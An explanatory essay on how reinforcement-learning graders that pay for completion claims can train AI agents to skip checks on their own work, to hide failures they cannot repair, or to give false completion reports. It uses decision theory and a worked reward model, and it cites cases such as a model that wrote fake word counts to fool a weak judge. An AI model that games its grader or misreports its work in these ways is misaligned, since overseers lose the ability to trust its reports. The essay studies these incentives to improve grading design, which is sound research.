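# When Training Rewards Make It Pay for AI Agents Not to Check Their Own Work

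## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs, and searching the web, and then tells its user what it has done. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more common. Self-verification, or checking, is any step an agent takes to find out whether its own work is right before handing it in, such as running a test or re-deriving an answer. If the grader approves work merely because the agent says it is finished, a check may add nothing to the score and may reveal a fault. One worry is that training could then produce agents that do not check their work.

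Suppose a coding agent has just written the play mode of a program for making video games. The code runs and the screens look right. The agent can now declare the work done, or it can run an end-to-end test, which means starting the program and trying to play a level as a user would. In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a similar case. A single agent had built a game maker from a one-sentence request, and at first the program looked much as the engineer expected. But one attempt to play would have exposed a fault. Characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to input because the link between the characters' definitions and the running game was broken.

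Simon Willison, a software developer, finds that agents that test their code manually often find problems the automated tests missed. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), describes agents as very reluctant to test end to end. He guesses, with low confidence, that failed tests were associated with poor reward in training.

The agent's statement that the play mode is done is a completion claim. It is a false completion claim if it conflicts with the state of the work (the game does not respond) or with the agent's own record (the agent ran the game, saw it fail and said otherwise). A failure report is an honest statement that the work is wrong, incomplete or unchecked, such as "I have not tried to play a level." The transcript is the full record of the attempt: the reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final message.

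### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the basic training cycle. The model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a reward, and over time it learns to produce the kinds of answers that score well. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It can be a program, a person, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict people's preferences.

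An outcome reward is given once, at the end of an attempt, and depends on the result rather than the steps. A correctness reward is an outcome reward based on a reliable test of the result, such as a known answer or a set of unit tests that the agent cannot see. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than one kind of grader for its reasoning model. A program compared final answers with known ones for mathematics and ran code against test cases for competition programming. A reward model scored responses to general requests, and it judged helpfulness by the final summary alone, not the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the mathematics and coding tasks because it had observed that they lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the designers intended.

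Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, uses scores to change behaviour by comparing attempts at the same question. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage, which the survey *RLHF* (2025) defines as how much better or worse an action is than the average action in the same situation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

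An outcome reward supplies only one number per attempt, and the algorithm has to spread it over thousands of steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. Each step therefore gets equal credit whatever it contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) points out. Like every other step, running a test becomes more likely if the attempt earned a high reward and less likely if it earned a low one, even if the test was the most sensible thing the agent did. Other methods assign credit more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step, and an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates a separate signal for each token.

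Four imaginary attempts at the play mode illustrate how this affects checking. In the first two, the agent skips the end-to-end test and claims completion, but the game is broken. In the third, the agent tests the game, finds the fault, repairs it and claims completion. In the fourth, the agent tests the game and finds the fault but fails to repair it, and says so. The table compares a grader that gives 1 for any completion claim with a correctness reward that gives 1 only if the game works.

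| Attempt | Reward for the claim | Advantage | Reward for a working game | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, claims completion (two attempts) | 1 each | +0.58 each | 0 each | −0.58 each |
| Tests, repairs the fault, claims completion | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Tests, cannot repair the fault, reports it | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the grader rewards claims of completion, the advantages of the two attempts that included testing add up to −1.15, so testing becomes rarer, even though one of those attempts produced the only working game. Under the correctness reward, the advantages of the same two attempts add up to +1.15, and testing becomes more common. The failure report still receives zero, the same reward as a false claim of completion.

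The argument does not require an agent that thinks about its reward, schemes or intends to deceive. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, but does not by itself create thoughts about reward or a desire for it. An agent could lose the habit of testing without ever representing that tests lower its score.

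### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The grader pays for claimed completion: the same work earns more with a completion claim at the end than with a failure report. (About graders.)
2. The grader often cannot tell a false completion claim from a true one. (About graders.)
3. A check can reveal a failure, but it cannot raise the pay for work that the agent could already have claimed as complete. (About agents: what their checks turn up, and what they do with the news.)
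4. Attempts without checks therefore score higher on average, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. (About learning.)

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, gives a small, clear example of a grader that rewards claims it cannot assess. A model had to write texts in which each sentence had a prescribed number of words, and the judge was a weaker model that counted badly. During training, the model discovered that it could write "(12)" after a sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. In the printed example, the model's reasoning acknowledges that the counts may not be exact, which already casts doubt on the claims in its answer. The researchers then requested a separate report, which a judge rewarded only for honesty, and in it the same model stated that it had not met the word counts. The model could therefore recognise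 the failure, but the reward for the main answer gave it no reason to mention it. The researchers chose a weak judge on purpose, so the experiment shows that such a grader can shape a model in this way, but not how many real training graders are that weak.

A grader has more to misjudge when an agent builds software or carries out research. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a logged summary can differ from what actually ran, so a reward computed from the summary can credit work the agent did not do. Some developers therefore reconstruct the actual execution and score that. A grader with access to the product itself can still be lenient. The Anthropic engineer set up a second agent to click through the applications and judge them. In early runs it found real faults, judged them minor and approved the work anyway. Its verdicts seemed reasonable only after several rounds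 of rewriting its instructions. That agent gave feedback during a build and did not assign a training reward, but a language model used as a training grader could well be lenient in the same way.

An outcome reward gives no credit for checking itself. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a judge to decide whether a computer-using agent has finished its job, notes that under a correctness reward, a correct verdict scores the same whether the judge reaches it directly or after probing the screen for evidence. A lucky guess also receives the full reward, as *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) observes. Checking can raise the reward only by changing the result that the grader sees. It often does so under a correctness reward, because the agent can fix the errors it finds. The claim that checking cannot raise the reward is therefore strongest when the grader would have accepted the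 uncorrected work too, and it weakens as the grader catches more false claims.

The argument also depends on what an agent does when a test fails. If the grader reads only the final message, an agent that sees the failure and claims completion anyway gets the same reward as one that never tested, and loses only the time the test took. Skipping the test can score higher only if running it can lower the reward. This happens if the agent sometimes reports the failure honestly and loses the reward, if the grader reads the transcript and marks the attempt down for a failed test, or if the training penalizes the extra steps. Checking lowers the expected reward when these losses outweigh the gains from repair.

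### Three claims to keep apart

People who discuss this problem can mean that skipping checks is optimal under a given reward, that training finds that optimum, or that agents now in use skip checks for this reason. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and each needs different evidence.

Whether skipping is optimal can be calculated once the grader's behaviour is known. Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming problem on which a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model. Fooling it is then the policy with the highest expected reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about questions and answers. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher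 expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise similar model that signals its uncertainty correctly. The parallel with failure reports is close, but it covers only what the agent says when it is unsure. An agent with a tool can also look for the answer, which may raise its chance of being right and so its expected score under the same rule. Researchers can work out the consequences of a reward rule from theory, and can study graders to measure the quantities that matter, such as how often a grader accepts false completion claims and how it scores failure reports and visible test failures.

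Knowing which policy would earn the most reward does little to predict which policy training will produce. Training compares the attempts within a group, and if they all receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the learning signal fades, as *RePO* (2025) notes. This happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, or when the model's attempts have become too alike. The algorithm can therefore select for or against testing only if the agent sometimes tests and sometimes does not; if it never tests, even a reward that would favour testing has no test to reinforce. Turner makes the general point that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy assume more thorough exploration than real training provides. A commenter on his essay accepts that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but objects that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient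 descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward.

Researchers can test this directly in controlled experiments by training copies of one model under different graders and counting how often each copy checks its work as training proceeds. The word-count experiment provides partial evidence. OpenAI reports that accuracy as scored by the weak judge rose over training while accuracy according to a stronger evaluator fell, so training improved the model's score with its grader but made it worse at the task. However, OpenAI tracked accuracy rather than checking, and a model can produce false word counts without having stopped counting.

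The claim about deployed agents is causal, and observation alone cannot settle it. A user who sees an agent hand in an untested game learns that the agent did not test it, or did not test it well, but not why. The agent may lack the skill to try out a game, or it may have learned from human text in its training data that programmers often stop at this point. Anthropic's engineer also describes models that begin wrapping up early as they approach what they estimate is the limit of their context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Greenblatt's guess about poor reward is another possible explanation. Researchers can use logs of deployed agents to measure how often agents submit unchecked work as complete. To trace this behavior to the reward, they need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or two copies that differ only in the grader used to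 train them.

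## When gathering evidence can lower expected payoff

The argument about graders requires a check that lowers the expected reward of the agent that runs it. If the check uses no resources, this can happen only when an assumption of a well-known theorem in decision theory fails. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions about the agent and its situation, a rational agent never lowers its expected payoff by looking at such evidence before it chooses.

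Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) reconstructs along with Good's answer in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In the puzzle, a gambler is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that and many other facts about the race. Under the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct, because each follows from the meanings of the statements involved. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer the figure based on more evidence. Good answered that a gambler who can get more evidence for free, and acts on it, can expect to do at least as well as one who declines it.

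Others had reached similar results before him. Frank Ramsey proved one in a two-page note that Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage gave a proof in 1954.

### The theorem and its proof

An agent must choose one act without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write u(j, i) for the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true, and P(i) for the agent's probability that it is. An agent that chooses at once takes the act with the highest expected utility, so its decision is worth

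maxⱼ Σᵢ P(i) u(j, i).

Now let the agent make an observation first. After result k it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule to P(i | k) and takes whichever act is then best. Before it looks, this plan is worth

Σₖ P(k) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(i | k) u(j, i).

Let f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(i and k) u(j, i), the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases in which result k occurs. Choosing at once has expected utility maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), and looking first has expected utility Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). Looking first never has lower expected utility, because the agent can still choose the same act after every result. Its expected utility is higher unless a single act is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

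Economists often express the same idea with a value function, which gives the highest expected utility the agent can reach for each state of belief. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains that this function is convex, and that information can be represented as a set of possible later beliefs whose average is the present belief. Because the function is convex, its average over the later beliefs is at least as high as its value at the present belief. The difference between these two quantities is the value of the information.

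Hosiasson described a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. Adding invented numbers to this case illustrates the theorem. Suppose the trip is worth 10 in fine weather and −6 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and fine weather and rain are equally likely. The trip has an expected value of 2, so without a forecast the photographer goes.

With a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, she goes if the forecast is for fine weather, because the trip then has an expected payoff of 6.8. If the forecast is for rain, the trip's expected payoff is −2.8, so she stays at home and gets 0. The two forecasts are equally likely, so her overall expected payoff is 3.4, a gain of 1.4. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, the trip still has an expected payoff of 0.4 after a forecast of rain. She then goes whatever the forecast, so the forecast has zero value.

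### What the proof assumes

The theorem needs five conditions:

- The evidence is free. If the better forecast cost 2, it would take away more than the 1.4 it adds.
- Looking does not itself change the payoffs. The weather is the same whether or not the photographer reads the forecast, and so is the way other people treat her.
- The agent may act on the result as it likes, which includes ignoring it.
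- The later self that acts on the result shares the aims of the self that decides whether to look.
- The agent has precise probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a more formal list: act-state independence, dynamic consistency, and priors that are proper and countably additive. Act-state independence means that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. Dynamic consistency means, roughly, that the agent will later carry out the plan it now thinks best. The condition on priors matters when there are infinitely many possible results. Without it, an act's expected utility may not equal the average of its expected utilities after each result, and the proof relies on that equality.

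Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, where an agent shifts its confidence without learning anything for sure, as someone might after glimpsing a cloth by candlelight. Good treated looking through one's own records as an observation like any other, so the theorem also supports consulting information one already has, provided that this takes almost no time or effort.

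However, the theorem concerns the payoff the agent expects given its own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose the photographer believes the forecast is right 80% of the time, when it is right only 60% of the time. She stays at home whenever the forecast is for rain and averages 1.8 per decision, but she would have averaged 2 if she had never read it. Hosiasson showed, for a series of bets, that if the probabilities guiding the choices match the real frequencies of events, a bettor with more evidence will actually gain at least as much as one with less.

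### Exceptions that come from the situation

Evidence can lower even an ideal agent's expected payoff if the agent has to follow a rule about how to use it. If the photographer's employer requires her to follow the 60% forecast, she again averages 1.8 instead of 2. She knows the forecast is too weak to act on, but she is not allowed to ignore it.

In economics, the best-known exceptions involve other people's reactions. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) compared information that one trader holds with information that everybody holds. In his example, every trader has 100 units of corn now. Later, each will have 200 units if one state of the world occurs (probability 0.6) or 80 units if the other does (probability 0.4). Before they know which state will occur, they can trade claims to corn in either state.

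A trader who secretly learns that the good state is coming can sell his claims to corn in the bad state, which he alone knows are worthless, and use the proceeds to buy another 133.3 units for the good state. The prospect of secretly learning the state raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns the state at the same time, the price of the worthless claims immediately drops to zero. Everyone then consumes what they would have consumed anyway, and expected utility stays at 9.54. "Information is of value only if it can affect action," Hirshleifer writes. Public information becomes useful in his model once people can also use it to redirect production.

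Public information is worthless in that example, but it becomes harmful when it stops people from trading to insure each other. Suppose a valley farmer harvests 100 units in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, while a hill farmer harvests 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Dry and wet years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he consumes, so both dislike risk. They can agree in advance to split whatever grows. The table gives the valley farmer's expected utility when a perfect forecast is available before they make the agreement.

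| Who sees the forecast | What happens | Valley farmer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The farmers agree to split the harvest | 7.07 |
| The valley farmer, in secret | He agrees only if his own harvest will fail | 8.54 |
| The valley farmer, and the hill farmer knows it | The hill farmer refuses any agreement | 5.00 |
| Both farmers | Whoever will have the harvest refuses | 5.00 |

The same forecast raises the valley farmer's expected payoff by 1.46 if nobody knows he has seen it, but lowers it by 2.07 if his neighbour, the hill farmer, knows. The hill farmer then has good reason to refuse to share, because a valley farmer who knows the weather will offer to share only when he has nothing to contribute. The valley farmer would therefore give up some payoff to avoid the forecast if he could prove he had not seen it. Such cases break act-state independence, and *Learning the Value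 of Value Learning* credits Skyrms (1984) with the point that Good's guarantee can fail in games for this reason.

Information can also change the payoffs when nobody else is involved. The survey *zoo of models of deliberate ignorance* includes cases in which knowing something would spoil another experience, as learning the end of a film might. Grossman and van der Weele, in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, model a person who cares about self-image and can find out how much a costly action would help others. If he learns that it would help a great deal and still declines to take it, he has to draw an unflattering conclusion about himself, which he can avoid by not finding out. He can still maximise expected utility, but his utility depends partly on what he believes about himself, so the evidence is not free in Good's sense.

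### A later self with different aims

Sometimes the agent itself will misuse the evidence. For example, a person might expect to be offered cigarettes at a party tomorrow. Smoking would bring a pleasure worth 3 and a later harm of either 4 or 10, with equal probability. Today the person gives the pleasure and the harm equal weight because both lie in the future. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, and the person will count the later harm at half its size.

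Without more information, tomorrow's self faces an expected harm of 7, counts it as 3.5 and declines to smoke, which today's self approves of. Suppose the person can learn the true harm today for free. If it is 10, tomorrow's self still declines. If it is 4, tomorrow's self counts it as 2 and smokes, which today's self values at −1. The information is therefore worth −0.5 to today's self. If she could bind herself not to smoke, the information would be worth zero.

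*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) analyses this problem for a person who consumes repeatedly and can learn about the harm by free sampling. It treats the person's successive selves as players in a game. When no self can commit the later ones, a self may stop sampling before it knows the answer, because a later self would act badly on the results. In this model, every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is strictly Pareto superior to the equilibrium with complete learning, meaning that it leaves some selves better off and none worse off.

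People can avoid information to indulge themselves as well as to restrain themselves. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free calorie information, which led at-risk subjects to eat significantly more calories. The paper's model attributes this to guilt, since a person who prefers present pleasure can overeat more comfortably without knowing the harm to their future self. The 58% figure alone does not establish that motive. Some subjects may have ignored the information because it would not have changed what they ate, in which case it has no value under Good's theorem.

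A conflict between present and future selves comes from the agent's own unstable preferences. The same loss can come from the agent's situation if someone else makes the final decision. For example, even a fully rational manager may prefer not to commission a report if a colleague with different priorities will decide what to do with it.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Some agents assign a range of probabilities to some events instead of a single one. Suppose a bettor knows that a coin is fair. She also knows that an urn holds only red and black balls, but knows only that between 10% and 90% of them are red. Someone tosses the coin and draws a ball, both out of her sight. She can pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. She follows a cautious rule called Γ-maximin, which ranks each option by its lowest expected payoff across all the probabilities she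 considers possible. The urn's contents don't affect the coin, so the ticket has an expected profit of 0.10, and she would buy it.

Before she buys, someone offers to tell her for free whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the ball was red, which may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If they do not match, it becomes the probability that the ball was black, which has the same range. In both cases the lowest expected profit on the ticket is now −0.30, so she refuses a ticket that was worth 0.10 before she received the information.

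Statisticians call this widening of the range of probabilities dilation. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that doing so avoids dilation. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), found that agents may pay not to see free data if they use rules such as Γ-maximin or have priors that are not countably additive.

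How strongly this counts against imprecise probabilities depends on whether the agent can commit to a plan. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories, and they identify the treatment of sequential choice as a key factor. A theorem in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that, for a single decision, the value of information is never negative if the agent can adopt a policy of ignoring the signal, but can be negative if the agent has to act on it. The bettor would keep her 0.10 if she could commit to buying the ticket whatever she heard. Molinari (2023) defends imprecise agents differently in *Trust the Evidence*, showing that they can still value evidence in the sense that they defer to the opinions of their better-informed selves.

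An agent with precise probabilities may also avoid evidence if it is averse to risk in a way that expected utility does not allow. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for such agents called risk-weighted expected utility. It values a gamble by taking the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. The result is ordinary expected utility if the function leaves probabilities unchanged, while a function that squares them gives bad outcomes extra weight.

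Suppose an agent squares probabilities when it values bets. It is offered a bet with a 70% chance of winning 3 and a 30% chance of losing 10. It values the bet at −10 + 0.49 × 13 = −3.63, so it declines. A free test is equally likely to give a favourable result, which would raise the chance of winning to 90%, or an unfavourable one, which would lower it to 50%. After a favourable result, the agent would value the bet at −10 + 0.81 × 13 = 0.53 and accept it.

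Before the test, however, the agent has to evaluate the whole plan of testing and then betting if the result is favourable. This plan has a 5% chance of losing 10, a 50% chance of not betting, and a 45% chance of winning 3. Its risk-weighted value is −10 + 0.9025 × 10 + 0.2025 × 3, or about −0.37. The agent therefore prefers to refuse the free test and decline the bet. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would also decline the bet if it could not test, but it would value the test at 0.85.

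The 5% chance of loss comes from misleading evidence, meaning a favourable result for a bet that will lose. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak shows that looking for more evidence is not instrumentally rational when the gains from accurate evidence do not make up for this risk. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that the agent need not be neglecting a duty to learn the truth. If Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even by epistemic standards, which concern accuracy and not practical gain. A critic can instead treat this conclusion as a reason to doubt that such risk-avoidance is rational.

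### What a negative value requires

The value of information is always the sum of a direct effect and a choice effect, both of which the agent assesses before it looks. The agent's default is the act it would choose without looking. The direct effect is the change in the default's value if the agent looks first and then takes the default anyway. The choice effect is the further change in value if the agent instead does what it would actually do after looking.

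For the agent in Good's theorem, the direct effect is zero and the choice effect is never negative. Looking lowers expected payoff only if at least one of these effects is negative and the other does not offset it. Fees, wary trading partners and damage to self-image act through the direct effect. Employers' rules, impulsive later selves, dilation and risk-weighting act through the choice effect. An agent that could look and still take its default would avoid the losses from the choice effect. If no result would lead the agent to depart from its default, the choice effect is zero, so any negative direct effect makes looking lower expected payoff.

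## A model of when checking pays under a given grader

Training can discourage an agent from checking its work only if checking lowers its reward. A small model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows when that happens. In the model, an agent has finished a piece of work and can either claim completion immediately or check the work first.

- p is the probability that the work is right.
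- c is the cost of the check, measured in reward. For now the check is perfect.
- r is the probability that the agent can repair an error it finds.
- q is the probability that the grader catches a false completion claim, and L is the fine it then imposes.
- h is the reward for a failure report.
- v is the visible-failure penalty, the reward the agent loses if the grader sees in the transcript that a check failed.

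An agent that claims its work is complete gets a reward of 1 if the work is right, which has probability p. If the work is wrong, the grader catches the error with probability q and the agent gets −L; otherwise it still gets 1. The expected reward for claiming that wrong work is complete is therefore u = (1 − q) − qL, and an agent that never checks has an expected reward of p + (1 − p)u.

When the work is right, a check only costs c. When the work is wrong, the result depends on what the agent does with an error it cannot repair. An honest agent reports it and earns h. Its value of checking, meaning its expected reward with the check minus its expected reward without it, is

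(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)h − v − u] − c.

A hiding agent reports the error only if the report pays at least as much as a false claim. Its value of checking is

(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)max(h, u) − v − u] − c.

If v = 0, the bracket in the hiding agent's formula is at least r(1 − u), which cannot be negative because u is at most 1. Checking then never loses more than its cost. Good's theorem leads one to expect this, because the hiding agent can always make the claim it would have made without checking. The loss can be larger only if the grader punishes visible failures, or if the agent is honest about what it finds and failure reports receive little reward. The honest agent has to report what it finds, just as the photographer has to follow a weak forecast.

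### Worked numbers

Let p = 0.7, r = 0.3, h = 0, c = 0.01 and L = 0. The table gives the expected reward of three policies under three graders.

| Grader | Claims without checking | Checks and reports what it cannot repair | Checks and hides what it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 20% of false claims, cannot see failed checks | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.948 |
| Catches 20% of false claims, deducts 0.5 for a visible failed check | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.798 |
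| Catches every false claim, ignores failed checks | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When the grader cannot see failed checks and catches a fifth of false claims, checking is worth −0.16 to the honest agent and +0.008 to the hiding agent. Adding a penalty for visible failures lowers the value of checking to −0.142 for the hiding agent. If the grader catches every false claim and ignores failed checks, checking is worth +0.08 to both agents.

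With v = 0, the honest agent breaks even on checking when the grader catches about 73% of false claims. If failure reports earn half credit (h = 0.5), that threshold falls to 38%. The hiding agent's threshold is only 11%, because it gives up no reward when a repair fails.

Real graders fall on both sides of the 73% threshold for rejecting failed attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports false-positive rates of at least 45% and at least 22% for two earlier judges, and close to zero for its own. In the model, checking would be worth −0.055 to the honest agent under a judge that accepts 45% of failed attempts, and +0.014 under one that accepts 22%.

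For the hiding agent, the arithmetic matches a formula from the economics of employment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) considers an agent whose extra effort costs c and raises its chance of success by Δ, and an employer who pays a bonus for verified success. If s is the strength of verification, the smallest bonus that makes the effort worthwhile is c/(sΔ). Here the effort is the check, Δ is (1 − p)r = 0.09, and q corresponds to s. The reward for completed work must be at least 0.56 when q = 0.2 and at least 5.6 when q = 0.02. As q approaches zero, the required reward grows without limit.

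### Checks that make mistakes

Real tests miss errors and raise false alarms. Suppose the check detects a share d of errors and wrongly fails a share f of right work. After a false alarm, the agent clears the alarm without doing harm with probability r, and otherwise treats the work as broken. The honest agent's value of checking becomes

(1 − p)d[r + (1 − r)h − v − u] − pf[(1 − r)(1 − h) + v] − c.

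Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured these rates for ten command-line agents. They found the point in each attempt where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, ran the official grader on it, and compared the result with what the agent's own checks had found. On average, the checks exposed 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones.

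With d = 0.61 and f = 0.10, the value of checking to the honest agent falls from +0.08 to −0.004, even if the grader catches every false claim. The agent gains 0.055 by repairing errors but loses 0.049 by reporting sound work as broken. The hiding agent still gains 0.045 from checking because it claims completion even when it cannot clear an alarm. Those claims are true 28% of the time and reporting failure would earn nothing, so even a perfect grader rewards an agent for ignoring its own alarms when its tests are unreliable.

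The agents that Luo and colleagues studied had more to gain from checking than the agent in the example. Only 32% of their first solutions were correct, and they repaired 49% of the errors they detected. With those averages, the formula gives checking a value of +0.18 for an honest agent under a perfect grader and −0.15 under a grader that catches a fifth of false claims. The measured improvement from first to final solution was about 25 percentage points, somewhat more than the model gives, perhaps because agents could keep checking after the first round.

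Whether honest checking pays depends heavily on how well an agent repairs the errors it detects. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten agents, repaired 24% of the errors it detected, while GLM-5.2 repaired 76%. With each agent's own rates, honest checking breaks even at a catch rate of 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and 30% for GLM-5.2. The same grader could therefore train a strong agent to check its work honestly and a weak agent not to.

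### What different grading designs reward

The next table again assumes a perfect check, with p = 0.7, r = 0.3 and c = 0.01. Unless a row gives other values, the grader catches 20% of false claims, imposes no fine, gives no reward for failure reports and ignores failed checks.

| Grading design | Setting | Honest agent | Hiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | q = 1 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Judge of the final message | q = 0.2 | −0.16 | +0.008 |
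| Judge of the transcript that marks down failed checks | v = 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.142 |
| Judge of the transcript that catches every claim a failed check contradicts | q = 1 after an unrepaired failure, 0.2 without a check | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Judge of the transcript that marks down claims with no check behind them | deduction of 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.208 |
| Partial credit for failure reports | h = 0.5 | −0.055 | +0.008 |
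| Fine for false claims | L = 4 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Partial credit and a smaller fine | h = 0.5, L = 1 | +0.005 | +0.026 |

A judge can discourage checking even if it doesn't penalize failed tests themselves. When it compares the agent's final claim with the transcript, a failed test gives it evidence to reject a false claim. If the agent never ran the test, that evidence doesn't exist and the false claim usually passes. The comparison therefore helps the judge catch lies about known failures but not errors the agent never checked for.

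Developers can correct this by rewarding unchecked claims less. In the judge that Rosset and colleagues built, claiming success without evidence counts against an agent's score for how well it carried out the task. *VeriCUA* rewards checking more directly, with a reward term for whether the judge it trains probed the screen at all. The economic model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also supports rewarding checks, since paying workers to verify AI output widens the range of workers who choose to do so. But a reward for checking also rewards an agent for running an easy test that cannot fail.

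A fine can make up for a low catch rate because the formula depends on the product q(1 + L). A grader that catches one false claim in five and imposes a fine of 4 gives wrong work an average reward of zero, as hidden tests do. The honest agent breaks even at a fine of about 2.7.

Too much partial credit creates a different risk, that the agent will give up without trying. If the grader catches every false claim, an unchecked attempt earns p on average, so reporting failure immediately earns more when h exceeds p. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw similar behaviour in a maze task. The agent earned 1 for solving the maze and a smaller reward for walking to an easily reached safe square. With a standard training method, the agent gave up on the maze at every safe-square reward they tried from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, it almost stopped using the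 safe square.

The learning algorithm was part of the cause. Once an agent chooses one outcome nearly every time, the training signal that could change that choice shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues changed the training objective so that the signal persisted. On competition mathematics, their most cautious model gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training, but it solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems.

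### When agents skip and when they hide

Hiding an unrepaired error beats reporting it when u > h, that is, when q < (1 − h)/(1 + L). If failure reports earn nothing and false claims carry no fine, this holds for every imperfect grader. When it does hold, checking and hiding beats skipping if (1 − p)[r(1 − u) − v] > c. At q = 0.2, a visible-failure penalty of 0.027 is enough to make skipping the better policy.

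The model therefore predicts that agents' faults will depend on the grader. If a judge reads only the final message and tests take little effort, training should favour agents that test their work, fix what they can and conceal the remaining faults. Skipping tests should become common when they take more effort than the reward from repairs justifies, or when the judge marks down the failures it sees. Honest failure reports should last only if they earn at least as much reward as false claims.

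Experiments on abstention support the prediction about honest reports, though they involve answering questions rather than checking work. In *TruthRL* (2025), training with a two-level reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero. A three-level reward that ranked "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer kept abstention at a meaningful level.

Luo and colleagues found that agents ran at least one check after 99.5% of complete first solutions, although the base prompt never told them to verify their work. Even deliberately listing a file to see that it existed counted as a check. Still, the high rate suggests either that checking itself did not lower these agents' expected reward in training, or that it did and training had not yet led them to stop.

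### Finding the best policy by sampling

Training can favour skipping the check only if some attempts skip it, even when skipping is the best policy. If an agent skips the check in 0.5% of attempts, about as often as the agents Luo and colleagues observed, a group of 16 attempts will contain an unchecked one only about 8% of the time, no matter how much skipping would increase the reward.

Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. At q = 0.2 and v = 0, honest checking earns 0.16 less than skipping. After about nine attempts of each kind, the typical chance difference between the two averages shrinks to the size of that gap. Checking and hiding the result earns only 0.008 more than skipping, so the same comparison takes about 1,500 attempts of each kind. Training under such a grader should therefore eliminate honest failure reports long before it determines whether the agent skips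 checks or hides their results.

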